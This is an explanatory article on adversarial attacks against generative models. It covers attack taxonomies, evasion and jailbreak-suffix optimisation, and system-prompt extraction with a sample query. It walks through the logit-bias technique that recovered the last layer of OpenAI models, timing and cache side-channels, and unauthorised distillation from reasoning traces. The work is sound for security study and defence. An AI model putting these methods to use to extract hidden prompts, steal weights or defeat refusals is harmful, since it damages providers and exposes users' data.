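# Adversarial attacks on generative models and what they imply for withholding model details

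## Generative models, the three attack classes and what an attacker can know

A generative model is a computer program that learns the pattern of a collection of examples and then produces new ones, such as text, images or sound. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make such a model reveal information, produce output its developer did not intend, or learn something wrong. The study of these attacks, called adversarial machine learning, first dealt with spam filters and intrusion detectors (programs that watch network traffic for break-ins), then with image classifiers, and later with generative models. Each time developers release a model, they must judge how much an attacker would gain from knowing how it works, because they have to choose whether to publish its weights, describe its training data, or show users anything beyond the finished output.

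### How a language model produces text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After "So long and thanks for", the model in their example gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities. If it picks "all", it adds that word to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, and now "the" has a probability of 0.77. Repeating this produces a whole answer. Models that work this way are autoregressive, and the probability they give to a whole text is a product, with one factor for each token:

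p(x₁, …, xₘ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₘ | x₁, …, xₘ₋₁)

Several stages lie between the text and the probabilities, and attackers care about them. The model first swaps each token for a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then rewrites these vectors repeatedly, so that each comes to carry information about the text around it. These intermediate vectors are the hidden states. The final one, at the last position in the text, has some number d of entries. The last layer multiplies it by a matrix with d rows and one column for every token in the vocabulary, which gives one raw score per token. Those scores are the logits. A function named softmax turns the logits u into probabilities:

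pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit does not change any probability. In the example, "all" must have a logit about 0.29 higher than "the", because 0.29 is the natural logarithm of 0.44/0.33. A log-probability (the logarithm of pᵢ) is the logit minus a constant that is the same for every token, so a person who sees the log-probabilities of the whole vocabulary knows almost as much as one who sees the logits.

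The numbers inside the layers are the model's parameters, loosely called its weights. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens. Training starts with random weights and has the model predict each next token in real text. The loss measures how bad each prediction was. For a single token, it is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the example, the loss is 0.82 if the next word was "all" and 2.53 if it was "that". The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to nudge the weights so that the loss falls fastest, and training repeats this step many times.

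### How an image generator produces pictures

Many image generators work through a compressed description of the picture. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data*, survey two designs. In a variational autoencoder, an encoder turns an image into a latent code, a vector typically much shorter than the list of pixel values, and a decoder turns the code back into an image. Training pushes the rebuilt image towards the original. It also adds a penalty that keeps the codes close to a standard bell-curve distribution, so a code drawn at random from that distribution decodes to a plausible new picture. A developer who only wants new images can discard the encoder after training. If people upload photographs for the model to edit, the encoder stays, and an attacker can tamper with the photographs.

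The other design is the generative adversarial network, in which a generator serves as the decoder. Instead of an encoder, it has a discriminator, a second network that learns during training to tell generated images from real ones. Diffusion models, a newer family, start from random noise and remove it step by step. Many do this on a latent code, then run a decoder on the result.

Sun and colleagues note that a classifier returns a label with a confidence score, whereas an image generator returns only a picture. Older attacks that relied on the score therefore work poorly on generators. But generators are designed to produce pictures that resemble their training data, and an attacker can use that resemblance.

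### The three classes of attack

Bauer and Bindschaedler (2021), in *Generative Models for Security*, sort attacks on machine learning into exploratory, evasion and poisoning attacks.

An exploratory attack extracts information about a model's training data, parameters, or hyperparameters (settings the developer chose, such as the number of layers). In membership inference, a common type, the attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training set. Exploratory attacks can harm the people in the data or the developer, whose engineering work has commercial value.

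In an evasion attack, the attacker doesn't change the model but crafts an input that causes it to make a mistake. The standard example is a stop sign with a few inconspicuous marks that cause a self-driving car to ignore it. A request for a poem or a portrait has no correct label, as a stop sign does, so Bauer and Bindschaedler describe evasion for generative models as causing the model to generate specific outputs. For example, an attacker might make a model meant to produce portraits generate pictures of shoes.

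A poisoning attack corrupts what the model learns from. In the backdoor version, the attacker adds a trigger, perhaps a small pattern in the corner, to many training images and gives them all the same label. The model learns to connect the two, so it gives that label whenever the trigger appears and behaves normally otherwise. Poisoning can also mean tampering with the model itself. In 2021 there was little evidence that poisoning worked on generative models. The survey's section on it relies on one piece of work, by Wallace and colleagues, on text classifiers and translation models.

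"Exploratory" had a wider meaning in older work. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) divided attacks into causative ones, in which the adversary influences the training data, and exploratory ones, which covered everything else. The exploratory category included an intruder searching for traffic that a detector will let through, which Bauer and Bindschaedler would classify as evasion.

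In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) use spam to illustrate the difference between exploratory and causative attacks. A spammer who disguises the wording of an advert is making an exploratory attack. In a causative attack, the spammer first sends harmless mail built from the advert's words. For example, the advert "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" becomes the harmless message "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at single words cannot tell the two apart, so once it has learnt to accept the harmless message, it lets the advert through.

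*Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (2017) still uses "exploratory" in the wide sense. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) uses the narrow sense, listing evasion separately and keeping "exploratory" for attempts to learn parameters, hyperparameters or training data. The narrow sense is more useful for questions about secrecy because it separates stealing a detail from using it.

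### How the classes fit NIST's taxonomy

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 100-2e2025), gives a finer classification. It sorts attacks on generative AI by what the attacker wants and what the attacker controls.

NIST recognises four attacker goals. An availability attack stops other people from using the system. An integrity attack makes the system produce output that serves the attacker. A privacy attack obtains restricted information, which NIST says includes the model's weights and architecture as well as personal data. NIST adds the fourth goal, misuse, for generative AI. Misuse means getting round the owner's limits on the model's output, usually with a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the model's refusals).

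An attacker may also have any of four capabilities. Training data control lets the attacker insert or change training examples. Query access lets them send inputs and read outputs. Resource control lets them edit documents or web pages that the model will read while it runs. Model control lets them edit the model's parameters.

| Class | Usual goal in NIST's scheme | Capability it needs | NIST's names for such attacks |
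|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Privacy | Query access | Model extraction, training data extraction, membership inference, prompt extraction |
| Evasion | Integrity or misuse, sometimes availability or privacy | Query access or resource control | Direct prompting attacks (including jailbreaks), indirect prompt injection |
| Poisoning | Any of the four | Training data control or model control | Data poisoning, backdoor poisoning, model poisoning |

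Some attacks on generative models don't fit neatly into the three classes. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and a chatbot that reads the page sends its user's private data to the attacker. The attacker's goal is to breach privacy, but the method is evasion, and the stolen data reveals nothing about the model. A prompt that makes a chatbot recite its developer's hidden instructions also relies on crafted input, but it belongs with the exploratory attacks because it reveals an internal detail. Fine-tuning circumvention, in which someone with model control trains the refusals out of a model, fits least well. It alters the model, as poisoning does, but often affects only the attacker's own copy.

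Vassilev and colleagues observe that model extraction is often a step towards another attack, because recovering the weights or architecture makes stronger attacks possible. A leaked detail may therefore lead to harm months later, through an evasion attack.

### White-box, gray-box and black-box access

Researchers classify an attacker's knowledge as white-box, black-box or gray-box. In NIST's definitions, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but can often send it queries. A gray-box attacker is between the two and might know the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data. The white-box assumption is often unrealistic, and researchers use it mainly to test a system against the worst case.

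Other papers define white-box access differently. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) use "white-box" for access to weights, activations (the values inside the network as it runs) and gradients, plus the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). They put training data, source code and documentation in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes the training procedure and source code in white-box access, but typically not the data, and treats access to log-probabilities as a separate level. A "white-box attack" in one paper may therefore assume much less access than in another, so it is worth checking which details the attacker actually used.

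Casper and colleagues also tabulate which attacks each level of access makes possible. With queries alone, a person can write attacks by hand, run gradient-free searches, or try attacks prepared on another model. A person who also sees the output probabilities can use them to guide a search. Attacks that compute gradients or directly alter the hidden states need more access than that.

The levels do not correspond exactly to "open" and "closed" models either. A company can let outsiders run any computation on a model without letting them copy it, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. Vassilev and colleagues count a public fine-tuning service as a form of model control, even if the company keeps the weights private.

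### The details a developer can withhold

"Internal details" here means anything about a model that its developer could either publish or keep back. The main ones are these:

- Weights. Anyone who has them can run the model in private, compute gradients and retrain it.
- Architecture, meaning the kind, number and size of the layers. It helps an attacker choose a similar model to practise on.
- Logits and log-probabilities. They show how close the model came to a different output, so an attacker can tell whether a small change to a prompt helped.
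- Training loss, both the formula that training minimised and its value on a given example. Models tend to have a lower loss on examples they trained on. One of the most efficient membership tests that Vassilev and colleagues describe is simply to check whether the loss falls below a threshold, such as the average over the training examples.
- Training data. The text or images may be private or under copyright, and a list of their sources tells a would-be poisoner which web pages to go after.
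- Reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that some models write before an answer. Many providers hide or summarise it, partly because a competitor could train on it.
- System prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's text.
- Safety-filter design: which checks run on inputs and outputs, and what sets them off.

Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker a great deal. Tramèr and colleagues got past 13 existing defences against evasion by designing attacks to suit each one. Vassilev and colleagues describe this work in their NIST report and conclude that developers should test a defence against people who know how it works.

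These details are also disclosed in different ways. A service can return log-probabilities and reasoning traces with each answer, and the developer can later stop returning them. The developer cannot withdraw published weights, because other people have copies.

### Evasion as an optimisation problem

Most computed evasion attacks share one mathematical form. The attacker has an input x, say a photograph, and a target output t, and looks for a change δ that solves:

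minimise L(f(x + δ), t) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the model and L is a loss that measures how far the output is from the target. The constraint keeps the change small enough that a person wouldn't notice it. The size of the change can be the number of pixels changed (the ℓ₀ norm), the ordinary distance between the original and changed pictures (ℓ₂), or the biggest change to any single value (ℓ∞). Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial example", instead looked for the smallest change that reaches the target.

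Evasion is very close to training, except that the attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the input. Both use the same gradient methods, which is why access to the weights is so convenient for an attacker.

To see how convenient, take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. It contains 150,528 numbers, any of which could go up or down. With the weights in hand, a single backward pass through the network gives the slope of the loss for all of them at once. Goodfellow and colleagues' Fast Gradient Sign Method takes just one step from there:

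x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Every number moves by ε in whichever direction lowers the loss. Projected gradient descent, a stronger method, takes many smaller steps and pulls the image back inside the permitted range after each one. An attacker without the weights could get the same slopes by changing one number at a time and querying the model after each change, but that takes about 150,000 queries per step.

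Score-based attacks estimate the gradient from the confidence scores or logits that a service returns. Decision-based attacks use only the final label, for example by moving along the boundary where the model's answer changes. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods of this kind typically fool a classifier in fewer than 1,000 queries.

An attacker can also compute the change on a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and then try it on the target. Such attacks often transfer, apparently because models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between classes. Demontis and colleagues found that success depends mainly on the target's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. So withholding gradients makes evasion harder but doesn't rule it out. Some defenders tried to build models whose gradients were useless to an attacker, but the Obfuscated Gradients attack beat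 several of these defences by replacing the missing gradient with an approximation.

Text is harder than images. The attacker typically adds a string of tokens s to a forbidden request x, and wants the reply to open with some agreeable phrase y, such as "Sure":

minimise −log p(y | x, s) over all strings s of k tokens

Tokens are discrete, so the attacker can't improve a string through small continuous changes. Trying every string is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-token strings. A gradient still helps the attacker choose which substitutions to test. Without one, the attacker falls back on random search or a proxy model. Log-probabilities are sensitive because, as the formula shows, the quantity the attacker wants to minimise is itself a log-probability.

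### What to ask of each attack

Barreno and colleagues left the value of secrecy as an open research question in 2006. They asked whether all exploratory attacks (in their wide sense) are trivial for an adversary with full knowledge of a system, and which attacks remain possible for an adversary who knows nothing. They listed "information hiding" as a defence, but without much confidence in it. Following standard security practice, they assumed that everyone knows the learning algorithm. They also thought it unclear how much a defender gains by keeping the training set secret, because an adversary who knows the subject can guess some of its contents. Still, they expected ignorance to make attacks harder. An attacker who doesn't know what kind of boundary a classifier uses might need a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space, while one who knows the algorithm might need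 only a few.

There is probably no general answer to whether details of generative models should be withheld, but the question can be examined for individual attacks. It depends on which detail the attacker needed, not just which details the researchers had, and on whether the attacker could have got it anyway by asking the model, estimating it from queries, or using an open model as a stand-in. It also depends on how much withholding the detail hurt customers who had a use for it or outside auditors, who, Casper and colleagues argue, cannot do rigorous work through queries alone.

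An attacker who wants to copy a system prompt needs its exact wording, and query access alone can be enough to get it. Vassilev and colleagues report that a small set of fixed queries, such as "Repeat all sentences in our conversation", recovered more than 60% of prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. Withholding a system prompt makes it harder for users to understand why the chatbot answers as it does, and a developer who puts anything damaging in one should expect some users to read it.

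## Recovering the last layer of OpenAI's models through the API

A chatbot can repeat its system prompt because the prompt is part of the text it processes, but an attacker has to infer its weights from its outputs. Researchers call this model stealing, and before 2024 they could recover weights precisely only from small networks. The usual methods fed a network arbitrary real numbers, changed them slightly and measured how the output changed. A commercial language model accepts only tokens, returns numbers of limited precision, and is orders of magnitude larger than the networks those methods could handle.

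In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed how to recover a single layer of a model, starting with the last instead of the first. The team, which included researchers at Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and OpenAI, used only the API (application programming interface), through which a customer's software sends prompts to a model and receives the results. For $16 in fees, they recovered the final weight matrix of two OpenAI models, up to an ambiguity explained below. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in early 2024, so the cheap version of the attack no longer works.

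### Why logits reveal a model's width

Call the final hidden state g, the last layer's matrix W and the logits z. Then:

z = W g

Carlini and colleagues write W with one row per token and h columns, where h is the number of entries in the hidden state (called d in the previous section), also known as the model's hidden dimension or width. The width is much smaller than the vocabulary size. For example, Meta's LLaMA 7B has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

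Imagine a tiny model with four tokens and a width of 2. The rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), and three prompts produce the hidden states (2, 1), (1, 3) and (0, 2). The logit vectors are:

W(2, 1) = (2, 1, 3, 1)

W(1, 3) = (1, 3, 4, −2)

W(0, 2) = (0, 2, 2, −2)

The attacker sees only the right-hand sides. Although vectors with four entries could point anywhere in a four-dimensional space, the third vector here is −0.4 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. A fourth prompt would also give a mixture of the first two, because any hidden state with two entries is a mixture of (2, 1) and (1, 3), and multiplying by W preserves mixtures. The vectors therefore have rank 2, meaning that two of them are enough to build all the others, and this rank equals the width of the model.

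With a real model, the attacker sends more than h random prompts and stacks the logit vectors as the columns of a matrix Q. If H is the matrix of hidden states, then Q = WH, so the rank of Q cannot exceed h. The rank equals h unless the hidden states or the columns of W span fewer than h dimensions.

Rounding errors complicate the counting, so the attacker uses a singular value decomposition, which writes Q as U Σ Vᵀ. The entries of Σ, the singular values, measure how far the collected vectors extend along each of several perpendicular directions. For the toy vectors, they are about 6.98, 2.88 and 0. In a real model, rounding turns the zeros into very small numbers, so the attacker looks for the point where the values fall by the largest factor. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the number of large singular values grows with each new prompt until it levels off at about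 2,048.

Finding the width takes far fewer API queries than finding W, because the attacker doesn't need the whole vocabulary. Any set of somewhat more than h tokens will almost certainly give the same rank.

The method can also show which kind of normalisation, LayerNorm or RMSNorm, the model applies before its last layer. Unlike RMSNorm, LayerNorm subtracts the average of the hidden state's entries, which removes a dimension. If the attacker subtracts the average logit vector from each logit vector, the rank drops by one only for a LayerNorm model. Carlini and colleagues saw this drop in OpenAI's ada and babbage.

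### Recovering the matrix itself

The decomposition that gives the width also gives most of W. Since Q equals both WH and U Σ Vᵀ, multiplying by V on the right gives:

U Σ = W (HV) = W G

The attacker can compute the left side. G is an unknown h × h matrix, so the attacker knows W up to a change of coordinates.

An attacker can't resolve all of this ambiguity from outputs alone. In the toy model, doubling the first column of W and halving the first entry of every hidden state leaves the logits unchanged. The rows of W become (2, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (2, −1), the first hidden state becomes (1, 1), and its logits are still (2, 1, 3, 1). The attacker can't see the earlier layers that produce the hidden states, so they can't tell from the logits which version is running.

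Normalisation narrows the possibilities for W by placing the hidden states on a sphere, which W stretches into an ellipsoid. An attacker who fits an ellipsoid to the logit vectors learns W up to a rotation. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, explains that logits alone cannot determine that rotation, because rotating the hidden states one way and W the other leaves every logit on every prompt unchanged.

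Fitting the ellipsoid also requires a number of logit vectors that grows with the square of the model's width, and computing time that grows with its sixth power. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the fit only on a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) calculated that at OpenAI's September 2025 prices, the queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo. By their rough extrapolation, the computing time for a typical model of that size would be thousands of years.

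### How the API gave away the logits

No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned complete logit vectors. OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also accepted a logit bias, a number between −100 and 100 that a customer could add to the logits of up to 300 chosen tokens before the softmax. Customers used the bias to block certain words or restrict a model to a few permitted answers. An attacker could use it to push any token into the top five.

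The attacker doesn't know the constant that separates these log-probabilities from the logits, and it changes with every bias, but it cancels when the attacker compares two tokens from the same reply. So the attacker leaves the most likely token R alone, adds a bias B to some other token i, and compares the log-probabilities y that come back:

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

In the earlier toy example with logits (2, 1, 3, 1), the third token is the most likely, and an API that shows only the top two tokens never returns the fourth. When the attacker adds 10 to the fourth token's logit, the API returns log probabilities of −0.0005 for that token and −8.0005 for the third. The difference is 8, and subtracting the bias of 10 gives −2, which correctly places the fourth token's original logit 2 below the third's.

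Each reply gives log-probabilities for five tokens. One serves as the reference, so each query yields four new logits, and a full logit vector for a 100,000-token vocabulary takes 25,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of queries by biasing one token so heavily that the model kept repeating it. Each repetition acted as a new, slightly longer prompt, and the API returned log-probabilities for each one.

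They also showed that much tighter limits would not have been enough. Suppose an API reveals only the top token's log-probability and lets the customer lower a token's logit by exactly 1. Lowering the fourth toy token raises the top token's probability from 0.610 to 0.644, and the attacker can calculate from that change that the fourth token's probability was 0.083.

Even if the API stops returning log-probabilities as a defense, an attacker can still measure the gap between two logits. The attacker sets the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the token with the highest logit, and raises the bias on another token until the model picks that one instead. The bias at which the choice switches equals the gap, which is 2 in the toy example. A binary search finds this bias by halving the range of possible values with each query.

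Carlini and colleagues compared how many queries these methods need and how precise their results are. With log-probabilities, they needed 0.25 queries per logit and got 23 bits of precision. Without them, a plain binary search took 10 queries per logit for about 7 bits, and an improved search, which biased many tokens at once, took 3.7 queries for 18 bits. A one-token reply carries limited information, and they calculated that under simple assumptions any method relying on such replies needs about 3 queries per logit for 18 bits. Withholding log-probabilities alone therefore means an attacker needs at least ten times as many queries per logit, but can still recover the logits.

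Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently discovered nearly the same attack in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They estimated that mapping the full space of possible outputs for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost about $500 with log-probabilities and $16,000 without. They noted that an attacker pays this only once and can share the result. After that, the number of queries needed for each new full output is proportional to the model's width rather than its vocabulary size, so withholding log-probabilities slows an attacker much less.

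### What the researchers recovered

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to attack five of its production models. They first tested the method on six open models. In the table, the error in W is the root-mean-square difference between the true and recovered entries, using the G that minimises it. For comparison, a randomly initialised matrix gives an error of about 0.02.

| Model | True width | Recovered width | Error in W | Cost of width | Cost of W |
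|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 0.0004 | – | – |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 0.0006 | – | – |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 0.00003 | – | – |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00004 | – | – |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00008 | – | – |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.00005 | – | – |
| OpenAI ada | 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.0005 | $1 | $4 |
| OpenAI babbage | 2,048 | 2,048 | 0.0007 | $2 | $12 |
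| OpenAI babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1,536 | not attempted | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| OpenAI gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | unpublished | correct | not attempted | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| OpenAI gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | unpublished | correct | not attempted | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The method made only one sizeable error, on GPT-2 Small, because it counts the dimensions that a model uses. At the usual numerical precision, GPT-2 Small's hidden states occupy only 757 of the 768 available dimensions. Finding ada's width took up to 2 million queries, and recovering its matrix took up to 20 million.

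OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right but asked the team not to publish the figures for the gpt-3.5-turbo models. Finlayson and colleagues did publish an estimate for a slightly later version. They collected nearly 6,000 output distributions in February 2024 and saw the singular values drop between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the count. If 504 of their samples were corrupt, a width of 4,096 would look like 4,600. They also guessed that the model had about 7 billion active parameters, because models of that width typically do. The measurement supports an upper limit of about 4,650 on the width, while the estimates of 4,096 and 7 billion depend on assumptions about how developers usually build models.

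### What one layer is worth

In LLaMA 7B, the last layer has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or 131 million, which is about 2 per cent of the model's weights. An attacker who recovered it this way would still not know G, which has another 16.8 million entries. Nobody can run a model with 2 per cent of its weights, and distillation, which means training another model on the target's answers, is a cheaper way to get a working imitation.

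Carlini and colleagues saw "no immediate practical consequences" of learning the layer. They suggested that it could make other attacks easier, but did not test this. The width was itself commercially sensitive because it gives some indication of a model's size, and OpenAI had declined to publish such details for GPT-4. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* later described a way to use the low-dimensional structure of the outputs to recover hidden prompts from log-probabilities.

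Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer below, because earlier layers are non-linear and the argument about rank needs a purely linear step. Khilar gives another reason to doubt that the attack can go deeper: in a small simulated network, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix could change without affecting any output, so no number of queries would reveal them. That proportion follows from the simulation's design, in which the inputs used only 8 of 64 dimensions, and it may be smaller in a real model. Khilar leaves open whether such a limit can be proved for realistic architectures.

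### The defences and their costs

The attack relied on two features of the API and the knowledge that language models end in a linear layer narrower than their vocabulary, and it needed no inside information about the target. Carlini and colleagues describe several ways providers could respond and the drawbacks of each.

| Defence | Effect on the attack | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Prevents it | Constrained output, and steering a model without retraining it |
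| Replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens | Prevents it | Any adjustment subtler than a ban |
| Refuse queries that use both logit bias and log-probabilities | Makes it about 10 times as expensive | Seeing the probabilities after applying a bias |
| Limit the number of biased queries per prompt | Prevents it for models wider than the limit allows | Some privacy, since the provider must track queries across all accounts |
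| Add noise to the logits | Makes the recovered W less accurate | Accurate probabilities |
| Add false dimensions to W after training | Gives the attacker the wrong width | A little precision in the output |
| Add a wide non-linear step before the logits | Prevents it | Memory and speed |
| Look for suspicious patterns of queries | Uncertain, as attackers have beaten similar detectors | Provider effort |

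Some of these defenses have drawbacks. The non-linear step must be wider than the vocabulary, so with 100,000 tokens the new final matrix would have more than 10 billion entries, which is more than the total number of parameters in LLaMA 7B. A limit on biased queries must not depend on the model's true width, or the limit would reveal that width.

Noise hides the matrix W better than it hides the model's width. In Khilar's simulation of a model 64 wide, noise about as large as the logits themselves raised the error in W roughly 10,000-fold compared with the lowest noise level, yet the singular values still dropped at the point that reveals the width. Running the model at lower precision adds a little noise, but Carlini and colleagues still recovered the same width from LLaMA 7B at 16, 8 and 4 bits.

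### What OpenAI and Google changed

The team describes the disclosure in a 2024 blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They had the basic idea in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They warned the affected companies in December. After the standard 90 days, Google introduced changes, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited the combined use of logit bias and log-probabilities, which made the attack much more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

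According to Carlini and colleagues, customers could still apply a bias after OpenAI's narrow change, but it no longer affected the top log-probabilities that the API returned. Anyone who wanted hidden logits then had to use the slower search.

Carlini and colleagues concentrated on how to close the leak, while Finlayson and colleagues thought the benefits of this access outweighed the harm and saw no need for providers to change their practices. They argued that a competitor gains little from knowing a model's width, but customers can use the space of possible outputs as a fingerprint. If the logits change but the space doesn't, the provider has probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If the space changes too, the provider has probably retrained the whole model. The fingerprint could also expose a company that sells someone else's open model as its own.

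Later work strengthens their point about customers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a test that detects small changes to a model by requesting the log-probabilities for a single token, cheaply enough to run continuously. Tests that use only the model's text are weaker. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites one that found 11 of 31 Llama services departing from Meta's original weights, and a study in which such tests failed about half the time to detect quantisation (storing weights at lower precision to save money). A customer who can't see log-probabilities may therefore miss an unannounced switch to a cheaper version of the model.

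Providers have nevertheless become stricter. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-5.2* allows log-probabilities only when the customer turns the model's reasoning off. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer reported that the GPT-5.4 series returned a log-probability for the chosen token but an empty list of alternatives. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, 2026) finds that most commercial providers now reveal one score per generated token and accept no logit bias. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs from an API without logit bias.

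### What an API still reveals

A short list of log-probabilities can reveal the number format a company uses for its model's logits, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*. BF16, a common 16-bit format, can represent only 65,536 values. The attacker assumes that the first logit is one of these values and, for each candidate, calculates the constant that the softmax would have subtracted. The attacker then adds that constant back to the other 19 log-probabilities and checks whether the results are also BF16 values. If the model's logits were in a finer format, all 20 would be very unlikely to fit by chance.

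The method indicated 32-bit logits for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0, and BF16 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The longer account, *precision extraction*, calls the leak relatively minor and notes that a little random noise would stop it. It also says that the current frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer expose log-probabilities. This is broadly true, but OpenAI documented partial access for GPT-5.2.

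Ellis's method, NightVision, uses response times, which Carlini and colleagues had deliberately left out of their analysis. It estimates a model's width through the restricted kind of API, then combines that estimate with the delay before the first token to estimate the number of layers and parameters. On 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23 per cent on average. For models with more than 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and parameter count came within 53 per cent. An error of 23 per cent would place LLaMA 7B's width between about 3,150 and 5,040, whereas the 2024 attack found it almost exactly. The restrictions therefore limit the known methods to a rough estimate of the width and prevent them from recovering the entries of W.

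Response times can also reveal a model's design. Many providers save the intermediate results for recent prompts, so a new prompt with the same beginning gets a faster answer. This works when each token's internal values depend only on the tokens before it, as in the decoder-only design that most chatbots use. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, found timing evidence that OpenAI's embedding model, which turns text into vectors for search, has this design, which OpenAI had not disclosed publicly. More seriously for privacy, they found that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared saved results between customers. An attacker could send a guess at someone else's prompt and learn from a fast reply that the guess was right.

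An outsider can estimate a model's size without scores or precise timings. The research organisation Epoch AI has used prices and generation speed, with an acknowledged uncertainty of a factor of two or more. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* uses the number of facts a model can recall. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses texts that almost every developer trains on, such as religious works and classic novels. The more accurately a model continues short fragments of these texts, the more it must have memorised, which sets a minimum for its number of parameters. The method correctly ranked the larger and smaller products within a company's range of closed models. A provider could hide response times by adding random delays, but it would have to make the model worse at continuing well-known texts to defeat Nikolić's test.

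## Copying a model's abilities from its answers and hidden reasoning

An attacker who recovers exact weights through an API gets one layer of the model at best. A competitor who wants a model that can do the same work would find it easier to use distillation, which trains another model on the original's answers. Distillation without the owner's permission is an exploratory attack that aims to copy the model's abilities, and it requires only a customer account.

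*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the AI industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes distillation as a cheap way to pass skills from a large "teacher" model to a smaller "student" with little loss of performance. Leading developers routinely distil their own models to make the cheaper versions they sell, but they object when competitors distil those models.

### How a student learns from a teacher's text

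In the version of distillation that Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible output. An outsider would need log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary to do this, and commercial APIs return a short list of them at most. Sequence-level distillation avoids the problem. The teacher answers a large set of prompts, and the student trains on the answers as if they were ordinary text. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer y₁, …, y_T, training minimises:

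L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the student assigns to each token. This is the usual training loss, computed on text written by the teacher instead of a human.

How much the student learns depends on what the text contains. For example, 533 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by neither 3 nor 5. A student that trains only on the answer, 533, learns nothing that would help it answer the same question for 7 and 11. A reasoning trace would include the steps: there are 333 multiples of 3, 200 multiples of 5 and 66 multiples of both, so the answer is 1,000 − 333 − 200 + 66 = 533. The student gets practice at each step, and the same steps work for other numbers. Real traces also contain ideas that the model tried and dropped, which a polished answer leaves out.

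Several earlier projects trained smaller models on another model's reasoning. *TraceForge* (2026), a paper on synthesising reasoning traces, cites Distilling Step-by-Step and DeepSeek-R1. Distilling Step-by-Step trained small models on a teacher model's rationales as well as its answers, and DeepSeek-R1's developers used selected reasoning data to pass its reasoning abilities to smaller models.

According to 许, in the Chinese news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, Anthropic found that a student trained on the full traces of its Claude Opus 4.8 model scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. A student trained on summaries of the traces scored 71.8 per cent. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all withhold the full traces and show customers a summary at most.

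### The campaigns that Anthropic and the US government described

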